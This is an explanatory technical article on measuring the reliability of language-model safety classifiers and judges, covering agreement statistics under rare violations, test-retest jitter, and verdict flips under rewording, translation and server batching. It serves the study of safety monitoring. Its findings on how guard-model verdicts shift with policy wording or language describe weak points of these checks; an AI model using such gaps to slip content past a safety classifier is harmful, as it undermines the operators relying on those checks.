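# Measuring the reliability of language-model policy classifiers as raters

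## Policy classifiers and why they can be studied as raters

A policy classifier is a language model that takes in a written policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict on whether the content breaks the policy. Companies use policy classifiers to screen users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, to moderate posts on online platforms, and to grade the behaviour of new AI systems before release. Engineers tend to call the model a guardrail or guard model when it filters live traffic, and a judge or grader when it scores test results, but the job is much the same. Human content reviewers did this job first and still do a good deal of it, checking comments against a rulebook and deciding which ones stay up.

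Human reviewers disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. A language model can also return a different verdict when someone repeats the same call or rewords the policy without changing its meaning, and a second model given the same policy may disagree with the first. Education researchers have spent about a century measuring this kind of inconsistency in people who mark essays, and several groups have recently applied their methods to language models.

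### What goes in and what comes out

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) write the verdict as a function of two inputs, v = J(π, τ), where π is the policy, τ is the item (in their study, the record of what an AI agent did), and J is the model that judges the item. J also includes a number of further choices that the notation doesn't show separately.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's guard model of the same name. Each prompt to the model has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with a description of what is and is not acceptable under each, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line listing the categories the content violates. Each of those two words is a single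 token, the unit of text that a language model produces at one step, so software can use the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as a score.

Google's ShieldGemma works on the same principle but asks a narrower question. Its prompt contains one rule, such as a ban on hate speech, and the model's answer begins with "Yes" (the content violates the rule) or "No". The ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, convert the log likelihoods of the two tokens, LL(Yes) and LL(No), into a score:

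$$\text{score} = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

A larger T shrinks the gap between the two answers, and a larger α pulls the score towards one half. For its main comparisons, the team set T to 1 and α to 0, so the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.54 and "No" 0.36, the score is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.6.

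The operator turns a score into a verdict by choosing a threshold. A message that scores 0.6 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 and passes at 0.7. The verdict is produced by the whole *configuration*: the model, the policy wording, the prompt template around it, the decoding settings (which govern how software picks each next token) and the threshold. "Llama Guard flagged this message" is shorthand for "a configuration using Llama Guard flagged this message."

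### Fixed lists of harms and policies supplied at the time of use

Meta trained the original Llama Guard to cover six categories of harm, using 13,997 prompts and responses that its in-house testers had labelled. ShieldGemma also covers six types of harm. The newer Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and, according to NVIDIA's developer page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, accepts images as well as text. *ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, 2025) introduces an image moderation model with three categories: sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content.

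OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models (anyone can download and run them) released in October 2025. The developer writes a policy on any subject and sends it to the model with the content to be classified. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to find posts discussing cheating, which no general list of harms would include. OpenAI contrasts this approach with traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy. Engineers label thousands of examples under the policy, and the classifier infers a boundary from the labels. Changing the policy requires retraining a traditional classifier, but with gpt-oss-safeguard the developer edits the policy text instead.

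OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it gives a decision. In one common software wrapper, which Mozilla.ai documents under the title *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message (the standing instructions that precede the content) and the reply ends in the word VIOLATION or SAFE. Developers can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. They can read the reasoning to help with debugging, but it is weak evidence that the model applied the policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt.

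OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning takes enough time and computing power to make it hard to run on all of a platform's content. The October 2025 pair appears to be the current version. In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of teen-safety policies in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* and formatted them as prompts for the same models.

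*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) calls the two approaches fixed-taxonomy guardrailing and in-context policy guardrailing, and places Llama Guard and ShieldGemma in the first group. In practice, the two approaches overlap. Llama Guard has read its categories from the prompt since the first version. Inan and colleagues trained it to disregard categories missing from the prompt by deleting the violated categories from some training prompts and changing the correct answer to "safe". They also reported some success in applying it to new policies without further training. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, lists ShieldGemma 9B among the "bring-your-own policy" models, alongside gpt-oss-safeguard. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) notes that IBM's Granite Guardian now accepts user-defined risks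 without fine-tuning. *SingGuard* (2026) introduces a model with a built-in taxonomy of more than 80 fine-grained risk types, which an operator can narrow, widen or supplement with new rules at the time of use.

These models now take the policy as input text, so their verdicts could change when two people write the same rule in different words. A study of consistency needs to test whether they do. How well a model handles a policy unlike its training data is mainly a question of correctness.

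### Gates on items and gates on systems

A gate is a rule that turns verdicts into action, and verdicts feed two quite different sorts of gate.

An item gate acts on one piece of content. In the usual chatbot setup, according to Artificial Analysis, an input guard checks the user's prompt before the main model receives it, and an output guard checks the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, as an item gate on its image generation and its video generator, Sora 2, where it blocks unsafe outputs as they form. Item gates also screen content before it reaches human reviewers. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley et al., 2024) reports a pilot of a language model on a Google review queue that covered more than 20 policies. A single prompt caught 95.1% of the violating content, which let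 the model settle 41.5% of the queue automatically and left reviewers more time for borderline cases.

A system gate determines whether a whole AI system is released. A team runs the system on test prompts, a classifier judges every response, and the team releases the system if the share of violating responses is low enough. OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models in a similar way, to verify that they met its safety standards if someone used them as ordinary chatbots. Grading models checked each response against the relevant policy. On a set of demanding, realistic conversations about non-violent illicit activity, the larger safeguard model produced acceptable output 67.4% of the time, against 69.2% for the model OpenAI had built it from. OpenAI attaches no numerical cutoff to these results, but treating the 1.8-point gap as meaningful assumes that the graders are consistent to within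 that margin.

At an item gate, every flipped verdict changes whether a message is blocked, but at a system gate, flips matter only if they move the violation rate across the release threshold. Suppose a team will release a system if at most 2% of 10,000 test responses violate the policy, and the classifier flags 150 of them, or 1.5%. If rewording the policy flips 200 verdicts, 100 in each direction, the rate stays at 1.5% and the system still passes. At an item gate, the same flips would block 100 messages that had been allowed and allow 100 that had been blocked. If only 100 verdicts flip, but all of them to "violates", the rate rises to 2.5% and the system fails.

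Usage of these terms varies in the literature. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) uses "deployment gate" for a point where a judge's score decides whether a single response passes, which is an item gate as defined above.

### The analogy with human raters

Thomas and colleagues already describe an "LLM rater" working beside a "human rater", and the tasks of policy classifiers and human raters also resemble each other. An essay marker reads an essay against a marking guide, in a particular session, and gives a mark. These parts correspond to the parts of policy classification as follows.

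| | Essay marking | Content review | Policy classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing judged | An essay | A comment or post | An item |
| Standard | Marking guide | Platform policy | Policy text in the prompt |
| Rater | A marker | A reviewer | A model, with its template and settings |
| Occasion | A marking session | One reading | One call |

The comparison is useful because research on markers has found problems that simple agreement figures miss. Two markers can rank essays in nearly the same order while one consistently gives lower marks, a difference known as severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined 12 language models that scored 2,377 student essays, and found large differences in severity among models that tracked the human scores about equally well. In a policy classifier, severity is how readily it returns "violates", and a consistent bias in either direction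 can determine whether a release goes ahead.

Policy classifiers differ from human raters in several ways, some of which help the researcher. Thomas and colleagues estimated that a human rating cost on the order of 100 times as much as a model's. Sunkavalli collected 110,571 calls, with every available model scoring every essay at least three times, which is more than a panel of human markers could realistically complete. A human marker who sees an essay again may also remember the first mark and repeat it, and so look more consistent than they are. Separate calls to a model share no memory unless the developer puts earlier verdicts into the prompt, so the researcher can repeat a test within a minute. The timing of tests still matters for models that a provider hosts, because the provider can change or withdraw the model behind a name. One of Sunkavalli's 12 models became unavailable partway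 through the study.

Copies of a model are poor substitutes for separate people. When the ShieldGemma Team sent its data to three human raters and took the majority label, the other two could outvote one rater's mistake or blind spot. Three calls to one model share the same training, so if the model misreads a clause of the policy, it will probably misread it all three times. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but not more accurate. For the same reason, Thomas and colleagues say that a user's appeal against a model's verdict should not go back to the same model.

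What counts as the rater is also less clear for a model than for a human marker. A human marker is separate from the marking guide, but a general-purpose model becomes a policy classifier only when someone gives it a policy and instructions. Researchers may treat the prompt template as part of the rater or as a condition under which it rates. Either choice works if they state it, because the choice affects how consistent the classifier is found to be.

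### Reliability, validity and facets

*Reliability* is how consistent verdicts or scores remain when a condition that should not affect them changes. It is always relative to the condition being changed. For example, a classifier can return identical verdicts on every rerun but change them when someone rewords the policy.

*Validity* is how well verdicts reflect what the policy is meant to identify. Researchers usually check it by comparing verdicts with gold labels, which are reference verdicts that mostly come from trained human reviewers. Gold labels may include errors, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge of their own. A program that answered "does not violate" to every message would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because it would miss every violation.

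A *facet* is a condition of measurement that a study varies, such as the wording, the model or the rerun. Thomas and colleagues include this comment among their examples: "Bro you better apologize, you messed with wrong people." Google's reviewers judged that it broke no policy, but a reader could reasonably take it as a threat. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is always 0.5.

| Model | Policy wording | Call | Score | Verdict |
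|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Users "must not" threaten others | 1 | 0.46 | Does not violate |
| A | Users "must not" threaten others | 2 | 0.52 | Violates |
| A | Users "are prohibited from" threatening others | 1 | 0.61 | Violates |
| B | Users "must not" threaten others | 1 | 0.22 | Does not violate |

The table varies three facets: the rerun, the wording and the model. None of these is a property of the comment, so a reliable classifier would give the same verdict in every row. Other changes to a configuration should change verdicts, and it would be a mistake to count those flips as unreliability. Weng and colleagues treat replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" as a change of vocabulary only, but replacing it with "should avoid" as a weakening of the rule. Similarly, an operator who lowers the threshold to 0.4 has chosen a stricter standard, under which model A's score of 0.46 becomes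 a violation.

A study has to vary a facet to learn about it. *PolicyGuard* (2026), on a classifier for coding agents, reports a test of four models on the same 927 prompts with one frozen policy file, so differences in the verdicts come from the models and their reruns. A separate test uses one model and presents the policy as either ordinary prose or a structured data file, which isolates the effect of format. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) varies the model and the prompt in the same design, so the analysis can also detect whether models react differently to the same change of prompt. Agreement coefficients summarise how closely two sets of verdicts match, and variance components show how much of the variation comes from each facet.

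Zhu points out that when one model judges every item under one prompt, that model and prompt are a fixed, hidden condition of every verdict. The model's errors are mixed with the real differences between items, and no statistic computed from those verdicts alone can separate them. Zhu proposes obtaining gold labels or varying the scorer, for example by rephrasing its instructions.

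## How to measure agreement between verdicts when violations are rare

Suppose an engineer runs a policy classifier twice on the same 1,000 messages. Let *a* be the number of messages both runs flag, *b* the number only the first flags, *c* the number only the second flags, *d* the number both clear, and *N* the total. The arithmetic is the same whether the second run repeats the same call, uses a reworded policy, or uses another model.

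Raw agreement is the share of items that get the same verdict twice:

$$p_o = \frac{a + d}{N}$$

The flip rate is 1 − p_o. High raw agreement is easy to get when violations are rare. If 2% of messages break the policy, a program that clears everything will match a perfect classifier 98% of the time. Statisticians have therefore proposed coefficients that subtract the agreement one would expect by chance, p_e, and rescale what is left:

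$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance agreement, and when violations are rare, the result depends largely on that estimate.

### What each coefficient treats as chance

Write p₁ and p₂ for the shares of items that the two runs flag, and p for the average of the two.

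For Cohen's kappa, imagine that each run ignores the content and tosses a weighted coin for every item, with the weight set to that run's own flagging rate. Two such runs would agree this often:

$$p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Scott's pi uses one coin for both runs, weighted by the average rate, so p_e = p² + (1 − p)². Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of runs. Despite its name, it generalizes Scott's pi and not Cohen's kappa, as Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) point out in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers. With R runs, of which m_i flag item i, raw agreement becomes the average over all pairs of runs:

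$$p_o = \frac{1}{N R (R-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ m_i(m_i - 1) + (R - m_i)(R - m_i - 1) \right]$$

When calculating the agreement expected by chance, a single probability of a violation verdict suits repeated calls to one configuration, because nothing distinguishes the first call from the second. Two different models may differ in severity, so it makes sense to give each its own probability when comparing them.

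Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, put forward Krippendorff's alpha as the standard for content analysis, a field in which trained readers sort texts into categories. The formula for alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = \frac{NR}{NR - 1} \cdot 2p(1 - p)$$

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same chance model as Scott's pi, with a small correction for sample size that makes almost no difference on 1,000 items. Researchers like alpha mainly because it also handles missing verdicts, several raters and graded scales.

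Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, rejects the idea that raters guess on every item. In Gwet's model a rater guesses on some items and classifies the rest correctly. When at least one of the two raters guesses, they agree half the time. Nobody can see which items involved guessing, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the verdicts split, using 4p(1 − p). This is 0 if every verdict is the same and 1 if the verdicts divide equally. Multiplying by one half gives the chance term of the coefficient AC1:

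$$p_e = 2p(1 - p)$$

For yes-or-no verdicts this term never exceeds 0.5, whereas the chance term in kappa can approach 1.

The last approach drops the correction for chance and measures agreement on each verdict separately:

$$A_{\text{violates}} = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}, \qquad A_{\text{does not}} = \frac{2d}{2d + b + c}$$

If both runs flag the same number of items, the first figure is the share of one run's flags that the other run repeats. It has the same formula as the F1 score used in machine learning.

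The table applies all of these to two invented cases. In each, the runs disagree on 30 of 1,000 items.

| | Violations rare | Violations common |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 20 | 485 |
| Only first / only second flags | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 |
| Both clear | 950 | 485 |
| Raw agreement | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.56 | 0.94 |
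| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Agreement on "violates" | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Agreement on "does not violate" | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In the rare case, each run flags 35 items, so chance agreement for kappa is 0.035² + 0.965², or 0.932. Raw agreement exceeds this by 0.038 out of a possible 0.068, so kappa is 0.56. In the common case, chance agreement is only 0.5, so the same raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.94. For AC1, chance agreement in the rare case is 2 × 0.035 × 0.965, or 0.068, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement.

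Raw agreement is also an average of the two figures at the bottom of the table, weighted by how often the runs use each verdict. In the case where violations are rare, "does not violate" has 96.5% of the weight, so poor agreement on violations barely lowers raw agreement.

### Why kappa falls as violations get rarer

Cicchetti and Feinstein described the combination of high agreement and low kappa in 1990 and called it a paradox. Gwet works out where it comes from. Take two raters who are each right with probability s, on violating and non-violating items alike, and whose errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p_o = s² + (1 − s)², whatever the prevalence. Kappa does depend on the prevalence, r:

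$$\kappa = \frac{(2s-1)^2\, r(1-r)}{(2s-1)^2\, r(1-r) + s(1-s)}$$

When s is 0.985, raw agreement is 0.97 at every prevalence, but kappa falls from 0.94 when half the items violate the policy to 0.56 when 2% do, 0.39 when 1% do, and 0.06 when 0.1% do.

That looks like a defect in kappa until one counts the flags. At 2% prevalence, each run catches nearly all of the 20 real violations in 1,000 messages and also flags about 15 of the 980 innocent ones. More than 40% of its flags are false alarms, and since the errors are independent, the other run seldom repeats them. At one violation in 1,000, about 94% of the flags are false. The error rate is the same throughout, but a flag means less and less, and kappa falls accordingly. (Two runs of the same model would share many of their errors, so a real rerun would probably repeat more of the false alarms than this.)

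A little algebra makes the connection exact. Scott's pi can be rewritten as

$$\pi = \frac{A_{\text{violates}} - p}{1 - p}$$

When violations are rare, p is small and subtracting it changes little, so pi is close to the agreement on violations. Cohen's kappa is also close to it if the two runs flag at similar rates. In the rare case above, pi is 0.56 and agreement on violations is 0.57.

Vanbelle and colleagues use "agreement" for how close two assessments are, and "reliability" for how well an assessment distinguishes between the patients in a particular population. Kappa measures something close to reliability. If nearly all the patients are healthy, they differ little, and a small amount of error can outweigh the differences between them.

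A similar kappa can also occur with much lower raw agreement. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models to assign blame in everyday disputes, using a sample balanced across four verdict categories. Verdicts under different structured prompts matched only 67.6% of the time, for a kappa of 0.55. The runs in the rare case above have almost the same kappa but match 97% of the time.

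### The dispute over AC1

Gwet argues that kappa goes wrong at extreme prevalence because it estimates chance agreement badly there. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people as "+" or "−". Both say "+" for 118 people and disagree on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

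*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reviews the related complaint that Cohen's "always guess" model is unrealistic. Two experts may both say "+" most of the time because they recognize that most cases are "+", and the formula for kappa doesn't account for this. The objection is reasonable, because a classifier that clears 96% of messages is mostly not guessing.

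But Gwet's raters disagreed on seven people. One rater used "−" twice and the other used it five times, never for the same person. If "−" stood for "violates", the two runs would have produced seven flags with no matches. Agreement on the rare verdict would be zero, which an AC1 of 0.94 would not show.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, trace the difference between AC1 and kappa to the chance term. AC1 uses 2p(1 − p), which is how often two raters would disagree if each flagged items at random with probability p, whereas kappa uses how often random raters would agree. As a result, AC1 also depends on prevalence, but in the opposite direction from kappa, rising as verdicts become more lopsided at a fixed level of raw agreement. AC1 also need not be zero when the two raters' verdicts are independent.

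When violations are rare, AC1 can be high even if two raters seldom flag the same messages. Two programs that each flag a random 3.5% of messages will agree on about 93% of messages by chance. Their kappa is 0 and their AC1 is 0.93. A program that flags nothing, compared with a classifier that flags 30 messages in 1,000, gets an AC1 of 0.97. So a high AC1 on rare violations is very weak evidence that a classifier would find the same violations twice. It does show that most messages get the same verdict, but raw agreement shows that more plainly.

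Kappa and agreement on violations do better, but none of the coefficients in the table shows the direction of the disagreement. If the first run in the rare case flagged 30 items that the second cleared, and the second flagged none that the first cleared, every coefficient would stay the same to two decimals. But the first run would flag 5% of items and the second 2%, and a one-sided shift like that can decide the outcome at a system gate. The four counts show the direction, and anyone who has them can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

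### Six judges, translated and paraphrased responses

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest real example of the prevalence effect in safety verdicts. The study used two groups of queries. The first had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Fifty came from an existing safety benchmark, and GPT-4o mini adapted each one to five other places and cultures. The second had 56 queries on violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects.

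GPT-4o mini answered all the queries. The researchers then used Google Translate to put each query and response into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. For the regulated group, they also had GPT-4o mini rewrite every response in ten ways, for example more formally, more briefly, or with the conclusion first. Six models judged the results on six yes-or-no questions: whether each response was helpful, explained its decision, refused, gave enough warnings, was safe, and handled cultural cues properly.

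For each judge, the table shows how often the "safe" verdict matched across versions of the same response, followed by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Regulated, translated | Regulated, paraphrased | Violence group, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.25%, 0.46 | 77.90%, 0.34 | 94.67%, 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100%, undefined | 98.86%, 0.13 | 84.61%, 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.04%, 0.58 | 84.84%, 0.65 | 93.82%, 0.76 |
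| Command A | 98.67%, 0.09 | 98.37%, 0.08 | 94.62%, 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.07%, 0.51 | 97.52%, 0.49 | 97.39%, 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.75%, 0.29 | 98.17%, 0.63 | 95.47%, 0.75 |

Cohere's model Command A gave matching verdicts 98.67% of the time across translations of the regulated responses, but its alpha was only 0.09. If the 98.67% figure is an average over pairs of languages, the two numbers imply that the model returned the rarer verdict for about 0.7% of responses, or roughly 13 verdicts out of 1,800. When it gave that verdict in one language, it gave it in another only about one time in ten.

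Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself far more often, in about 20% of comparisons, and still had the highest alpha in that column. It called most of the regulated responses unsafe and a good number safe, so there was a real division for it to reproduce. GPT-4o mini gave all 1,800 versions the same verdict. Expected disagreement is then zero, and alpha would require dividing by zero. Perfect overlap of this kind says nothing about whether the model can recognize an unsafe response. (GPT-4o mini had also written the responses.)

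The judges were more consistent on questions with visible evidence in the text. In the violence group, alpha across translations was between 0.86 and 0.99 for whether the response refused, but between 0.02 and 0.80 for cultural sensitivity. The researchers also read some of Gemini's English and Hindi verdicts. In one case, the response gave a credit score range for a loan applicant without any warning. Gemini rated the English version safe but the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

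Agreement between different judges was worse. On the safety of the regulated responses, alpha among the six judges was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language, with overlap of 74% to 79%. For the violence group, alpha was between 0.42 and 0.61. Haiku accounts for much of the disagreement in the regulated group. Its safety verdicts matched those of the other judges only 45% of the time, because it objected to a language model giving such advice at all. It may have been following its instructions more closely than the rest, since the judging prompt listed advice in regulated domains, where bad guidance can have negative consequences, among its examples of unsafe content. A coefficient near zero shows that the judges are not applying the same standard, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, is applying the written one.

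Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the self-consistency figures. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran every model at its default settings, which usually allow some randomness, and did not repeat identical calls. Some of the changes attributed to translation would therefore have happened without it. Some of the paraphrases also altered more than style. One type strengthened the endorsement, another made it more cautious, and a third cut the response to a sentence or two. If a paraphrase removes an explanation, the judge is right to stop reporting one. This probably helps explain why alpha for the "explanation" question was between 0.24 and 0.47 across paraphrases, compared with 0.63 to 0.97 across translations.

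The researchers also ran Llama Guard 4 on the queries alone, and it labeled 64% of the regulated queries safe in English but only 30% in Hindi. These percentages show, without an agreement coefficient, that at least a third of the regulated queries changed verdict between the two languages.

### Exact match and kappa in 21 judges

Researchers use the same coefficients to compare a model with reference labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this for 21 models from nine providers on three benchmarks. In a task related to policy classification, each model read two answers to a question and chose the better one. On MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts, the model could also choose "tie".

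Every model scored much higher on exact match (the share of items on which its choice equals the reference label) than on Cohen's kappa. On MT-Bench, exact match was between 0.788 and 0.851, while kappa was between 0.376 and 0.511. The gap averaged 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench, and about 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to kappa's correction for chance.

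That explanation does not fit the numbers for MT-Bench. Following earlier work, the researchers calculated exact match only on items where the human label was not a tie. They describe no such exclusion for kappa, which appears to cover all the items. A model that picks a winner where the human saw a tie would therefore lower kappa without affecting exact match.

Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third. Correcting for chance lowers an exact match of 0.849 to (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.77. The table shows the same calculation for the models with the highest and lowest kappa on two of the benchmarks. It uses one half as the chance level for RewardBench, which has two labels in random order.

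| Benchmark and judge | Exact match | Kappa expected from chance correction alone | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.77 | 0.511 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.788 | 0.68 | 0.376 |
| RewardBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.956 | 0.91 | 0.898 |
| RewardBench, Qwen 3 8B | 0.829 | 0.66 | 0.616 |

On RewardBench, chance correction accounts for most of the gap. On MT-Bench, it accounts for about 8 of the 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the excluded ties are the most likely source of the rest. To explain the whole gap, chance agreement would have to be 0.69, which is far too high for three labels used roughly equally often. When two raters use the labels at similar rates, chance agreement under Cohen's formula falls as the labels become more balanced, although Norman and colleagues suggest that it rises.

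The study's advice to report kappa alongside exact match is still sound, as long as both are calculated on the same items. For policy classifiers, the equivalent mistake is to exclude items that reviewers found borderline from one figure but not the other.

### Where the cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.80 come from

Many researchers treat a coefficient of 0.80 as good and anything from 0.67 to 0.80 as tolerable. The argument for 0.80 goes back to Krippendorff, who remarked in 1980 that in content analysis, correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when the coding is less reliable than that. Computational linguists later adopted the figure for labelled text of all kinds. A second set of bands comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of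 AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

Neither set of numbers came from work on filters or releases, and neither applies to AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same set of ratings. On the Landis and Koch bands, that agreement is "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. Vach and Gerke advise against applying the bands to AC1.

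A fixed kappa cut-off is harder to reach when violations are rarer. Under Gwet's model of two equally accurate raters with independent errors, a kappa of 0.80 requires 94.7% accuracy when half the items violate the policy and 99.5% when 2% do, so the permitted error rate is about eleven times smaller. A cut-off of 0.80 could therefore be too strict for a filter that only sorts messages for human review, but it may be too lenient for one that blocks messages automatically. When violations are rare, a kappa of 0.80 still means that about one in five messages flagged on the first run is not flagged on the second.

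Rare violations also make the estimate of kappa less precise. Vanbelle and colleagues found that studies of agreement in their field seldom give confidence intervals, and recommend calculating them with the delta method, a standard approximation. For the rare case above, this method gives a 95% interval for kappa of roughly 0.41 to 0.70. Even with 1,000 items, the engineer cannot tell whether the classifier meets the 0.67 threshold, because the two runs together flagged only 50 of them. In the common case, the same number of items gives an interval of about 0.92 to 0.96.

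## Repeating the same call: test-retest consistency

The simplest way to get two sets of verdicts to compare is to send every item through the same configuration twice. Education researchers call this a test-retest study. Nothing changes between the two calls, so every flip, or changed verdict, counts towards jitter. A flip rate between two wordings or two models is little evidence of a difference between them unless it exceeds the jitter.

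### Why identical calls give different verdicts

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 1, the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so a guard model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3 will write it in about three calls out of ten. Lower temperatures make the most probable tokens even more likely to be picked, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable one (greedy decoding). Some configurations compare the probability of "unsafe" with a threshold instead of drawing a token, so sampling can't affect the verdict.

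When a model reasons before answering, repeated runs have many more places to diverge. One run of gpt-oss-safeguard might focus on a comment's joking tone and another on the threat it contains, and each run's verdict follows from its reasoning. Once the reasoning has settled the verdict, the model may give one of the two verdict words a probability close to 1. That probability is then a poor guide to how often a fresh run would reach the same verdict.

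Temperature 0 removes sampling but not all variation between calls. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in model serving. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1.0 gives 1.0078, but adding the two small numbers to 1.0 one at a time gives exactly 1.0, because each is lost to rounding.

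Servers usually process requests from several users in one batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so a verdict can depend on how busy the service is. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured this effect by running the same texts through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, alone and in batches of 32. The most probable next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%). At all 62, the raw scores (logits) of the two leading tokens were within 0.05 of each other. If only two tokens are in contention, a gap of 0.05 corresponds to probabilities of about 0.51 and 0.49. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so an engineer who repeats calls on an otherwise idle server could see perfect consistency and still get different verdicts under live traffic.

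The formula that converts logits into probabilities explains why near-ties matter so much. With two candidate tokens whose logits are z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

A small change δ in the gap between the logits changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If rounding moves the gap by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.001. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern by running prompts 50 times on four models, in batches of different sizes and on four types of processor. The logits varied by similar amounts at every probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

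For a guard model that answers with a single token, rounding should flip the verdict only if the score is already very close to the threshold. A reasoning model is more susceptible, because one changed token early on can change the rest of its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on a mathematics test under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The standard deviation of accuracy was 9.15 percentage points for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and 1.71 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers. Computing in 32-bit numbers removed the variation for both, though it takes more memory and time. The same mechanism applies to policy verdicts, but the percentages probably don't carry over, because a verdict needs less reasoning than a competition problem.

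Differences can also come from the software around the model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list the layers where an AI system's behaviour can vary, including the retrieval of background material, the code that parses the reply, and the rules for retrying after an error. If a configuration looks up past moderation decisions and adds them to the prompt, two calls that look identical to the operator may contain different text.

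### Ignored settings and fixed randomness

A model may run at a different temperature even when a request sets it to 0. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, used GPT-5-Nano to label 28,130 prompt-response pairs under a written safety policy. They set the temperature to 0 in their requests, but disclose that the model runs at a fixed temperature of 1. They stored the labels so that anyone repeating the experiments would use the same ones. This makes the later analysis repeatable, but each label is still a single draw, and the stored file does not show which labels would have changed on a second call.

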